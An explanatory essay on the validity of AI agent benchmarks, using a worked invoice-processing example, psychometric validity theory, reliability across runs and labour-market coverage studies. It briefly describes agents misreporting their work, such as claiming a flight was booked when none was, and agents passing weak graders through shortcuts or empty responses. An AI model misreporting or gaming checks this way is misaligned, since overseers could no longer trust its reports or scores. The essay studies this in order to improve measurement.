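# Whether AI agent benchmarks measure useful work, and what their owners must show

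## What an agent benchmark is and what validity means

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. Well-known examples cover software repair, customer service and web browsing. The main result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded. Developers quote pass rates when they release a model, and companies look at them before buying one. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes.

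Most of these readers want to know whether the agent can do useful work and don't care about the particular tasks. A pass rate alone is not enough evidence to tell them. The obvious place to look for the rest is the benchmark owner, meaning the person or body that builds, publishes and maintains the benchmark.

### How the score comes about

Suppose a benchmark owner has written 200 invoice-handling tasks. In a typical task, the agent receives a supplier's invoice and the related purchase order, and must enter the invoice in a firm's accounts if the two agree or flag it for a human if they don't. The task consists of those instructions and a definition of success. The environment is where the agent works, here a copy of an accounting program containing fictional suppliers and orders. The owner resets it before each task so that nothing carries over. The harness is the software around the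 model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, passes its commands to the accounting program and returns the results.

The model then attempts the task. It reads the invoice, issues a command, such as looking up order 4417, and uses the result to pick its next command. It repeats this, perhaps forty times, until it stops or hits a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt, which records every step, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader, which can be a set of automated tests, a human reviewer or another AI model, decides whether the attempt counts as a success. For invoices, a short program could compare the final ledger with the one the owner expects. If the grader records success on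 140 of the 200 tasks, the pass rate is 70%.

A set of questions with fixed answers needs hardly any of this. The model picks an option, and the scorer checks it against an answer key. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why agent benchmarks are more difficult. Tools and environments can break or leave shortcuts open, and the results are things like edited files and altered databases, which no one can check against such a key. The paper sets two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader records success if and only if the agent did the task.

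Both conditions fail in practice. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some airline requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. Similarly, if 60 of the 200 invoices in the invoice benchmark should stay out of the accounts, and the grader checks only the ledger, an agent that does nothing scores 30%. Those would be false passes, where the grader accepts work that does not do the task. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, also allow some false passes. Anthropic describes a false fail, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy, got the customer a better result than the expected one, and failed the task for it.

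Even a careful grader has to decide what counts as success. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) splits it into whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. An invoice agent could enter the correct amount but skip the manager approval required above €10,000 and release a payment it shouldn't have, and a grader that checks only the amount would still pass it.

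The 70% is also the score of a model and a harness together. On SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares this 9.5-point gap with the 2 to 4 points that papers often report as meaningful progress between models. The code connecting a harness to the benchmark can matter even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full adapter replaced a minimal one. These effects look unusually large, though. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled scores across benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness stayed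 within one point, while model averages spanned 27.2 points. A twenty-point gap between two models would therefore probably survive a change of harness, but a three-point gap may not.

### What people read into 70%

Here are some readings of the invoice score, roughly from the most modest to the boldest:

1. The agent passed 140 of these 200 tasks, on this occasion, with this harness.
2. It would pass about 140 of them again next week.
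3. It did 140 of them correctly, as an accountant would judge.
4. It would get about 70% of other invoice tasks of this kind right.
5. It can do 70% of an invoice clerk's work.
6. It is competent at bookkeeping.
7. It will save the firm money.

Only the top line follows from the score sheet. A clerk also phones suppliers, chases missing orders and notices when a supplier's bank details have changed. If the 200 tasks include none of that, 70% of them could be a small part of the job. A bolder reading can also be true when a milder one above it is false. For example, an agent that can do only 30% of a clerk's work might still save money if that work is the dull invoices and its mistakes are easy to spot, while an agent that can do 90% might lose money if it is expensive to find out which tenth is wrong.

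### Getting the same score again

Reliability is the consistency of a score over repeated measurement. It matters more for agent benchmarks than for most tests because an agent's early choices affect all its later ones, so two attempts at the same task can differ widely.

Suppose two agents both average 70% on the invoice benchmark. One passes the same 140 tasks every time. The other has a 70% chance on every task, so it might pass 130 tasks in one run and 150 in another. You can't tell them apart from a single run, but you can from repeated runs. The steady agent scores 70% whether success means passing all three of three attempts or just one. The erratic agent scores 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) under the first rule and 97% under the second. Researchers write the stricter measure as pass^k and the more lenient one as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a firm that wants its invoices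 right every morning, pass^k is more relevant.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much real agents' results vary between runs. It tested three models with two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The same agent's pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed.

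Their models were fairly small, but newer agents show much the same pattern. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs run faster, overall scores varied over three rounds with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points, while an agent's result on an individual task moved by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The ranking of the agents barely changed. Results on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another. Rankings are therefore more stable than overall scores, and overall scores are much more reliable than predictions of how an agent will do on a particular task.

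A score can be consistent without being valid. A grader that checks the invoice total but not the bank account could return 70% every week for a year while the firm pays the wrong people. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about human and AI raters, who can agree perfectly on a skewed set of tasks and so consistently measure the wrong thing. But a valid score does need to be consistent, because one that varies at random cannot predict much.

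### The kinds of validity

Most ideas about validity come from psychologists, who developed them for tests of people. In the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the American Educational Research Association and its partner bodies define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. An older approach divides validity into separate kinds, and this is still the handiest way to sort the evidence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains these kinds, which a committee of the American Psychological Association had distinguished shortly before.

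Content validity is how well a benchmark's tasks cover the work its score is meant to represent. The invoice benchmark has content validity as a test of clerks' work if disputed bills, credit notes and missing orders appear in it about as often as clerks handle them.

Criterion validity is how well scores agree with a separately measured outcome that people care about. A benchmark would have it if agents with higher pass rates also had more of their entries accepted by accountants at real firms. It is called predictive validity when the outcome comes later or in a new setting, for example if pass rates from March forecast how many entries the firm has to correct between April and June. For criterion validity, the tasks need not resemble the job. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score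 predicts something the employer does care about.

A construct is an ability or quality that nobody can observe directly, such as competence at bookkeeping. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. For the invoice benchmark, establishing construct validity means showing that the 70% reflects competence at bookkeeping rather than, say, skill at reading scanned documents or contamination, which is the presence of the tasks or their answers in the model's training data. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct or by letting something irrelevant affect the score, and many tests do both.

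One part of that evidence is convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct. Agents that do well on the 200 invoices should also do well on a bookkeeping test that somebody else built. The score should also correlate less closely with measures of unrelated abilities. If invoice scores correlate just as closely with scores on chess puzzles, the benchmark may be measuring general capability and little that is specific to bookkeeping.

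Specialists disagree about whether these are separate kinds of validity. The *Standards* treat validity as one thing with several sources of evidence, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep the kinds separate, partly because a test can be useful for prediction even when the construct behind it is unclear. The dispute changes little for someone reading a benchmark score, because both sides attach validity to an interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The *Standards* call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A mathematics test may be good evidence for placing pupils in their next course without being good evidence for judging their teachers. Similarly, the invoice benchmark could be valid for choosing between two agents that will enter clean invoices, but worthless for deciding how many clerks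 to employ.

### Claims about outcomes and claims about abilities

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim based on a benchmark score needs more evidence the further it is from what the benchmark measured. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain algebra textbook, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the benchmark measured that same thing. If it didn't, they ask whether the inference from the measurement to the claim is direct or relies on an intermediate construct. For example, high marks on Mathematical Olympiad problems need little additional evidence to support a claim of competence at textbook algebra, but far more to support a claim of human-level reasoning.

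Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as their worked example. The claim that a system answers such questions accurately mainly requires evidence that the questions cover the field and that the result carries over to other settings. The claim that it answers scientific questions in general requires evidence that GPQA scores correlate with success on other scientific questions, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence that the scores predict later performance. The claim that it can reason requires the most evidence. It was unclear whether GPQA separates reasoning from specialised knowledge and memory, and no one had compared its scores with other explicit tests of reasoning.

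The invoice readings can be sorted the same way. "It would pass about 70% of a fresh batch of such tasks" is about what the benchmark measured, and a well-drawn fresh batch would test it. "Accountants at this firm would accept 70% of its entries" is about something else that can be measured, so someone has to collect accountants' verdicts and compare them with the benchmark's results. "It is competent at bookkeeping" is about a construct, and no single comparison will settle it. Whether anyone can establish validity for such claims is disputed.

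### Useful work

"Useful work" seems a vague construct, but it becomes measurable if defined more narrowly as output that the person who needs it would accept and that is worth the money and checking time it requires.

The cost half of the definition can decide whether an agent's work is useful. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes per invoice, so 200 invoices take 20 hours. An agent processes them first and gets 70% right. The clerk then checks all 200 and redoes the 60 wrong ones from scratch, and the redoing takes 6 hours. If each check takes two minutes, checking adds 6 hours 40 minutes, and the firm saves 7 hours 20 minutes of the clerk's time, before counting what the agent costs to run. If each check takes five minutes, the total is 22 hours 40 minutes, which is longer than the clerk would take without the agent. The clerk's time breaks even at 4.2 minutes per check, or 70% of the six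 minutes needed to process an invoice unaided. These figures assume that the clerk catches every error, which is optimistic.

The pass rate is 70% in both cases. It doesn't reflect running costs either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a model whose score rose from 52.1% to 57.8% after a switch to a harness that used only about a 65th of the input text. Evaluations of agents seldom supply this missing information. Caban cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and only 15% covered both.

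A firm can record acceptance and checking time, so a claim about useful work in this sense doesn't need a theory of what bookkeeping ability is, but the record must be trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. For example, if an accountant approves entries without opening them, almost any agent will look useful.

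## Whether validity can be established, and who must show it

An accountant's approval can be as doubtful as the benchmark score it is used to check. Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and Cronbach and Meehl thought that validation could start from quite a poor standard. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer seemed worth using because its readings roughly agreed with touch. It then proved to be better than touch. Observers agreed on what it read, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually worked out why mercury expands, so it hardly mattered any more whether the readings agreed with touch.

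The same could happen with benchmarks, but it would take many separate findings that fit together. Theorists disagree about which findings count.

### What counts as showing it

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, somewhere, to things people can observe. A researcher validates a test by drawing predictions from the network and checking them. Their main example is a test claimed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlation with sweating would also make sense if the test measured academic ambition. But the scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, so the researcher can fairly safely drop that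 explanation.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose agents with high scores on the invoice benchmark are bad at finding planted errors in a ledger. The benchmark may not measure competence at bookkeeping, bookkeeping may be two skills that people wrongly treat as one, or the planted errors may have been unfair. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose among such explanations if they then test any revised theory on new data, but don't let them keep a claim whose predictions repeatedly fail.

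They also showed how to put rough limits on a test's degree of validity. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 × 0.40) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then at least 36% is tentatively relevant, and the true share lies between 36% and 84%. An owner could try this with invoice scores, using a test of reading scanned documents for the first correlation and accountants' verdicts for the second. The owner would need results from many agents, and the range would probably be just as wide.

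Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), extended validity from a judgement about what a score means to one that also covers the actions based on it. The consequences of using a test therefore matter, but only some bad consequences count against its validity. Suppose a firm dismisses two clerks because of the 70% score. If the benchmark left out disputed bills and the firm can't cope without the clerks, the measurement was at fault. If the score was right, the clerks' loss of work is a question of policy that a better benchmark wouldn't settle.

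In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that advice to gather many kinds of evidence encourages researchers to gather whatever is easiest. Kane proposed that they write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, find the assumptions most open to doubt, and collect evidence on those first. The completed reasoning, with the evidence for each step, is the validity argument.

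### Kane's four steps, with invoices

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who test doctors and nurses, divides Kane's reasoning into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

Counting 140 of the agent's attempts as successes assumes that the grader was right. To test that, the owner could ask accountants to re-mark all 200 attempts without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they reject 12 of the 140 passes and accept 5 of the 60 failures, the corrected count is 133 and the pass rate drops from 70% to 66.5%.

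Generalisation is the step from these tasks to all tasks of the same kind. If the owner drew the 200 tasks at random from a large pool, the margin of error around 70% is about 6 points either way. But the owner might instead have written 20 templates and made ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent always passes or fails all ten versions of a template together, the benchmark contains only 20 independent tasks, and the margin is about 20 points.

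Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the test to performance on the job. Real invoices may arrive as phone photographs, in the wrong currency, or from a supplier that has changed its name. A copy of an accounting program with fictional suppliers may include none of these problems. Direct evidence would come from a trial on live invoices in which accountants judge the results and someone compares their judgments with the benchmark score.

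The last step goes from a belief about the agent to a decision, and it can fail even if everything before it holds. Cook and Hatala's example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but guidelines no longer widely recommend it for screening. Healthy men often have high readings, which lead to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. Doctors still use it to monitor a cancer they have already diagnosed and treated. Likewise, an accurate score of 70% might justify letting an agent draft entries but not letting it release payments.

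The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and extra evidence for one step does not repair another. Suppose the owner spends the entire budget on expanding the benchmark from 200 tasks to 10,000, all of them clean typed documents. The margin of error shrinks to about 1 point. But at one firm, 40% of invoices are photographs, and the agent gets only 20% of those right. Its success rate there is 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%), while the owner reports 70%. The extra tasks made the reported rate more precise but did not correct for the missing photographs. Kane notes that test researchers have long favoured this sort of evidence, partly because its mathematics is rigorous and it needs no data from outside the test.

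A reader can use the steps to decide how far to trust a claim. If there is good evidence on scoring and generalisation but none on extrapolation, the reader can accept that the agent would get about 70% of similar invoice tasks right, but not any stronger claim.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this tradition studies the wrong thing. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores instead of cataloguing its correlations with other attributes.

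*Truth and evidence in validity theory*, a reply to Kane, uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials released. The chemists took measurements that they interpreted as measurements of phlogiston, and they had strong evidence for their interpretations. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, those measurements would seem to have been valid, although phlogiston doesn't exist.

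Like phlogiston, bookkeeping competence might not exist, at least as a single trait, in an AI model. In people, matching invoices, spotting fraud and closing the year's accounts tend to come from the same training, so one word covers them all. A model might have learned each of them separately, or one without the others. In that case no benchmark could be a valid measure of its bookkeeping competence, even if the scores correlated well with other things.

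The objection has much less force against a claim about useful work in the narrow sense, which doesn't depend on any attribute inside the agent. For claims about an ability, agents are in one way easier to study than people, because a researcher can reset an agent and give it the same invoice with a single change. A new supplier name or page layout should not change the pass rate, while a missing purchase order should stop the agent from entering the invoice. If the pass rate changes or the agent enters the invoice anyway, the score depends on something other than bookkeeping.

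Kane's critics do seem right about one popular kind of evidence, the correlation between benchmarks. Scores on two bookkeeping benchmarks may correlate because both benchmarks measure bookkeeping, because both reward general capability, or because both leaked into the training data, and the correlation would look the same in each case.

### Testing benchmarks for AI, and the doubts

The best reason for optimism about establishing validity is that some researchers have tried. *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examines popular medical benchmarks, which their builders assemble rather arbitrarily from licensing exam questions. Developers use the scores to support claims as large as "reasoning like a physician". The paper argues that researchers can and should test such benchmarks empirically for construct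 validity, and it reports significant gaps in that validity from proof-of-concept experiments with real clinical data.

That counts against the benchmarks, but it also shows that clinical data can test a claim of validity. Showing that a benchmark falls short is easier than showing that it doesn't. A clear mismatch can refute a broad claim, while agreement with one hospital's records supports only a claim about similar hospitals. Cook and Hatala compare validity to a scientific hypothesis, which evidence can support or refute but never prove. Establishing validity can therefore only mean supporting an interpretation well enough for the decision that depends on it, and they ask for more evidence when a wrong decision would do more damage.

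Critics have raised several doubts about whether even this much is possible for AI. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticized the use of benchmarks as measures of general ability. Their title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. They argued that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, had come to stand for vision and language understanding in general, though each was a limited collection assembled for particular reasons. No finite set of tasks, however large, can represent an ability with no boundaries.

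This argument seems correct, and it applies to "useful work" as much as to "intelligence" if useful work means anything that anyone might pay for. It does not apply to "entering supplier invoices at small European firms", which is bounded, so an owner can list the tasks it covers and sample from them. Raji also co-authored the medical paper, which is consistent with this argument because one can think that nobody can validate a benchmark of everything and still want people to validate narrower ones.

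Another doubt is that the evidence behind many tests comes from people and may not apply to models. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually spent years around patients, so the exam only has to test a fraction of the skills a doctor needs, but a model can pass it without having the other skills. Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem, or changing irrelevant context, may hurt a language model's performance when it would hardly affect a person's. A model that is bad at producing a required data format can also appear to lack abilities it has.

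So the methods for validating tests of people can be used for agents, even though the findings about people don't carry over. Messick applied the principles of validity to scores for groups, objects and institutions as well as persons, and held that whether a score keeps its meaning from one population to another is an empirical question. Clerks who do well on invoice tasks make good bookkeepers, but the owner of an invoice benchmark cannot use that as evidence about agents. Somebody has to check whether agents that do well on the tasks are also good at bookkeeping.

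A score may also lose its meaning once developers optimise for it. Salaudeen and colleagues warn of "teaching to the test", where further training raises the score without improving the capability the developers care about. This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. Bean and colleagues regard contamination as "basically inevitable", because training sets are now too large to clean thoroughly. Messick described a human equivalent decades earlier, a musician whose sight-reading exam happens to use a piece the musician has already practised.

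Cronbach and Meehl noted that a test still measures something worthwhile if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but not if it improves only the scores. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of invoices and its benchmark score rises from 70% to 90%. If its score on new invoices that the developer has never seen also rises from 70% to 88%, the agent has mostly learned to handle invoices. If that score reaches only 72%, the agent has mostly learned the benchmark. There is some evidence that gains commonly carry over to new tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues cite work from 2015 to 2024 in which training methods that raised scores across several benchmarks also tended to help on new, real-world tasks. It is less clear whether that still holds for agents under heavy commercial pressure, and a benchmark's owner can find out only by keeping some tasks private or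 continually writing new ones.

The last doubt would probably take the most work to answer. Cook and Hatala write that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group of people for which it was collected. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students have the minimum competence to pass a paediatrics course. Evidence that the exam does this would not justify using it to license paediatricians. If evidence about students doesn't apply to residents in the same hospital, it is hard to see why evidence about one AI model should apply to the next. And by the time anyone has followed a model through six months of real invoices, its developer may have replaced it.

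In practice people rely on old evidence, and Cook and Hatala accept this if someone has thought about which differences matter. When the model is new, some steps of the argument need fresh evidence more than others. The evidence that the tasks resemble clerks' work still holds because it doesn't depend on the model. The evidence on the grader partly holds, but a more capable agent may find a way to pass that earlier ones never tried, so the owner should re-mark a sample. The link between scores and accountants' verdicts needs the most attention. Cronbach and Meehl consider a questionnaire with many scales for vocational interests. If thirty of the scales had predicted people's later careers in line with the theory, it would be pedantic to have no confidence in the thirty-first. Similarly, a link that had held for a dozen quite different models would deserve trust with the next one, subject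 to a small check, but a link tested on only one model would deserve very little.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Cronbach and Meehl write that before any evidence is in, "the burden of proof is on the test." They want nobody to use a test as a measure of a trait until its proponent has shown that predictions made from the test hold up. They say a test's author should state the proposed interpretation, how well the author thinks the evidence supports it, and what the evidence and reasoning are. They call it an ethical duty to keep unsupported interpretations from passing as truths, and they count a claim as supported only if the evidence is public.

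The benchmark owner is the obvious candidate for the duty to show validity. An owner who names a product the Bookkeeping Competence Benchmark has claimed that it measures competence at bookkeeping, and people are normally expected to back up their claims. The owner also holds the tasks, the grader's code and often the logs of each attempt. If the tasks are secret, as they may have to be to prevent contamination, outsiders can't audit the grader even if they are willing to pay for the work.

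The owner may also gain from the result. If the owner of the invoice benchmark sells a bookkeeping agent and that agent comes top, the result could be biased even if nobody cheated. The owner chose which invoices to include, what counted as success and when to publish, and any of these choices could have favoured the agent. Academics have interests too, since creating a widely used benchmark can advance a career. Cronbach and Meehl mention the investigator's ego as one factor in whether a failing test is rescued. A conflict of interest is a reason both to demand evidence from the owner and to distrust evidence that only the owner can see. An owner with a stake in the outcome should therefore let someone without one inspect the tasks and logs, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

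The main argument against requiring validity studies is their cost. A doctoral student and two colleagues can write 200 tasks, but they can't follow a dozen agents through a quarter's invoices at ten firms. If nobody could publish a benchmark without such a study, small academic teams would stop publishing them, and the field would depend on companies that can afford the studies but often have something to sell.

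This objection is strong against part of the burden and weak against the rest. At ten minutes per attempt, accountants could re-mark one agent's 200 attempts in about 33 hours, and without that check the team hardly knows what its own score means. The objection is stronger against the trial at ten firms, but the team can avoid the trial by not making the claim that requires it. Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that more ambitious interpretations need more support, so a modest one is easier to defend. Three people can defend the claim "This benchmark compares agents on clean typed invoices." But Bean and colleagues, who helped review more than four hundred AI benchmarks, report that about half the papers gave no clear definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure. If an owner hasn't proposed an interpretation, readers supply their own,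 and nobody can tell which one the owner should defend.

The other argument against putting the burden on the owner is that other people make claims the owner never made. The team writes that its benchmark tests "clean typed invoices", and a vendor's advertisement changes this to "does 70% of a clerk's work". It would be unreasonable to expect the team to prove the vendor's claim.

In educational testing, the 2014 *Standards* of the American Educational Research Association and its partners make validation a joint responsibility of the test's developer and its user. The developer supplies evidence and a rationale for the intended interpretations, and should caution users about likely interpretations that no one has evaluated. The user judges whether the evidence holds in the setting where they will use the test. A user who wants to interpret the scores in a new way must justify that interpretation.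 Cronbach and Meehl had similarly held that a user who rejects the test author's theory must validate the test personally.

A laboratory that advertises a score from someone else's benchmark is a user in this sense, and what it must show depends on what it claims. If it reports that its model passed 70% of the tasks, and names the harness and settings, it must show that it ran the benchmark properly. For the rest, it can rely on the owner's evidence, as far as that evidence goes. If it publishes the 70% under the heading "ready for your accounts department", it has proposed its own interpretation and needs evidence from accounts departments, which the owner's reputation for careful work can't replace.

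A laboratory is also an unusual test user. The *Standards* have separate chapters for the responsibilities of test takers and test users, who in a school are mostly different people. A laboratory trains the model that takes the test, may run the test itself, chooses which results to publish, and sells the model, so it has a greater conflict of interest than most benchmark owners. It also has evidence that the owner lacks, such as what was in the training data and, if customers allow it, how the model's work turned out for them.

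It makes sense to ask each party for the part of the argument it can check. The owner can answer for the grader and the choice of tasks, and the laboratory can answer for contamination and its advertising claims. The buyer has to make the final decision, because only the buyer knows what a wrong payment would cost. An owner still shouldn't ignore how a score is used after publication. If an owner runs a public leaderboard and knows that laboratories quote it as proof that their agents can replace clerks, the owner can at least write at the top of the page that nobody has tested that claim.

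## How far benchmark tasks represent the work people do

Passing a benchmark is evidence that an agent can do a clerk's job only if the tasks represent the work clerks do. This condition is called content validity, and it is one of the easier ones to investigate because it doesn't require running an agent. A researcher can compare the benchmark's tasks with a list of what people do at work.

### Benchmarks compared with the labour market

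*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the work people do in all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The paper uses O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve, and organises this work by domain and by skill. The domain list has 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, which divide into occupations, such as accountants, and then into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill list has 41 activities, such as getting information, in four groups: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

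A language model, GPT-5, did the sorting. It received each task's instructions along with the full classification, and listed every category that the task involved. An invoice task, for example, might belong to both financial operations and office support, and involve both getting information and working with computers. To save money, the researchers drew small batches of tasks from the larger benchmarks until new batches added almost no new categories, so GPT-5 sorted only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They then calculated coverage:

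coverage = categories that at least one task involves ÷ all categories in the classification

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 work domains (56.5%), which are job families, and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%), which are general work activities. Coverage of skills is higher because a single task usually draws on several activities, even if it belongs to only one or two kinds of job. A benchmark with more tasks can cover fewer domains. WebShop has 12,251 online-shopping tasks and covers 8.7% of the domains, while nine projects from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance jobs, cover 21.7%, and the 220 professional tasks in GDPval cover 47.8%.

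Wang and colleagues report that two people checked the sorting of 90 randomly chosen tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. Their appendix instead describes three graduate students checking 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. By either account, about one in ten results is open to dispute. Some tasks could fit more than one domain. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or computing.

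The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its work is digital. Law has 0.3% of the examples and is 70% digital, while architecture and engineering has 0.7% and is 71% digital. The shares of examples are based on a total of 19,179, which is more than the number of tasks sorted, presumably because a task in two domains counts twice. Law therefore has roughly 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks. A figure as small as 0.3% is rough because one in ten sorting results is open to dispute, but sorting errors can't explain why programming dominates.

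Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They focus mostly on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by how important each activity is to each job. They rarely test interacting with others, which is part of nearly every job.

How much this mismatch matters depends on the claim being made. A company choosing a programming agent doesn't need SWE-bench to cover legal work, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming agents could speed up other kinds of work too. The mismatch is a problem when someone averages scores from these benchmarks and presents the result as progress on work in general.

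### What a coverage figure can hide

A category counts as covered if it contains one task. A benchmark with 199 clean invoices and one disputed bill therefore gets the same credit for disputes as one with a hundred of each. The figure also depends on how finely the categories are divided. One task about journal entries covers the whole family of business and financial operations, including its budget analysts. Coverage across the classification's 743 occupations that involve computer use would probably be far below 56.5%. But the 23 families include physical work such as manufacturing, so not all of the ten uncovered families are office work that benchmark owners overlooked.

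O*NET lists activities and rates their importance, but the ratings don't show how long each one takes. A clerk's list, for example, includes entering invoices and arguing with suppliers without showing which takes more time. Wang and colleagues say their employment figures for skills only approximate relative importance. The digital shares have a similar weakness. A language model labelled each listed task as digital or physical, so the 88% for management is a share of listed tasks, not of managers' working time. A difficult conversation with an employee is neither, so it's unclear how the model would label it.

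Coverage also doesn't measure difficulty. Finding the total on an invoice and working out why a year's accounts don't balance can fall into the same category. The researchers studied difficulty separately by dividing recorded agent attempts into small steps, each with its own goal, and counting the steps. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps. Even in software engineering, where agents do comparatively well, success fell sharply as the number of steps rose. Benchmarks can therefore cover a domain with only short tasks and omit the longer ones, where agents may be much weaker.

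### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration on programming largely to convenience, because owners favour domains where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. A program can run an agent's code and test it, but there is no comparable test for whether a manager handled a complaint well.

Developers who start from records of real work still have to choose tasks they can reproduce and judge. RealReplicaBench is a benchmark of online commerce from the Alibaba.com team that makes Accio, an AI agent for merchants. In *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, an August 2026 column on agents' low success rates in real work, the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes how the team chose its tasks. The team started with about 1.6 million complete conversations, extracted 200,000 workflows, and distilled these into about 2,000 with high commercial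 value. It then kept 107 that it could reproduce and whose results it could judge.

The owner's account, *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026), matches the first and last stages of the selection. Zhang writes as president of Alibaba.com and uses a newer name for the benchmark, CommerceAgentBench. The article gives the 1.6 million conversations, the 200,000 recorded workflows and the 107 tasks, and sorts the work into seven categories. It omits the 2,000 and the criteria for the final cut.

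Each stage changes what a score on the 107 tasks can represent. The conversations apparently come from people using Alibaba's own agent, so work that merchants never thought of giving to an agent was missing from the start. Selecting for commercial value removes the small chores that may fill much of a merchant's day. The last cut removes about 95% of what was left. A workflow is hard to reproduce if it depends on a live supplier whose answers may change. Its result is hard to judge if experienced merchants could reasonably disagree about it, such as whether to trust a new factory or how firmly to write to a customer who pays late.

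The tasks that survived are hard. In one, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a laptop-stand project forward that day. The requirements are scattered over ten emails and change partway through. The agent must find the cheapest qualified supplier among twenty, some with confusingly similar names, and flag three suspicious emails that ask for payment to a different account. It must also save a draft reply to the supplier, schedule a meeting and write a summary in a fixed format. A program then runs 42 checks, and the agent gets no credit for the task if it fails any of them.

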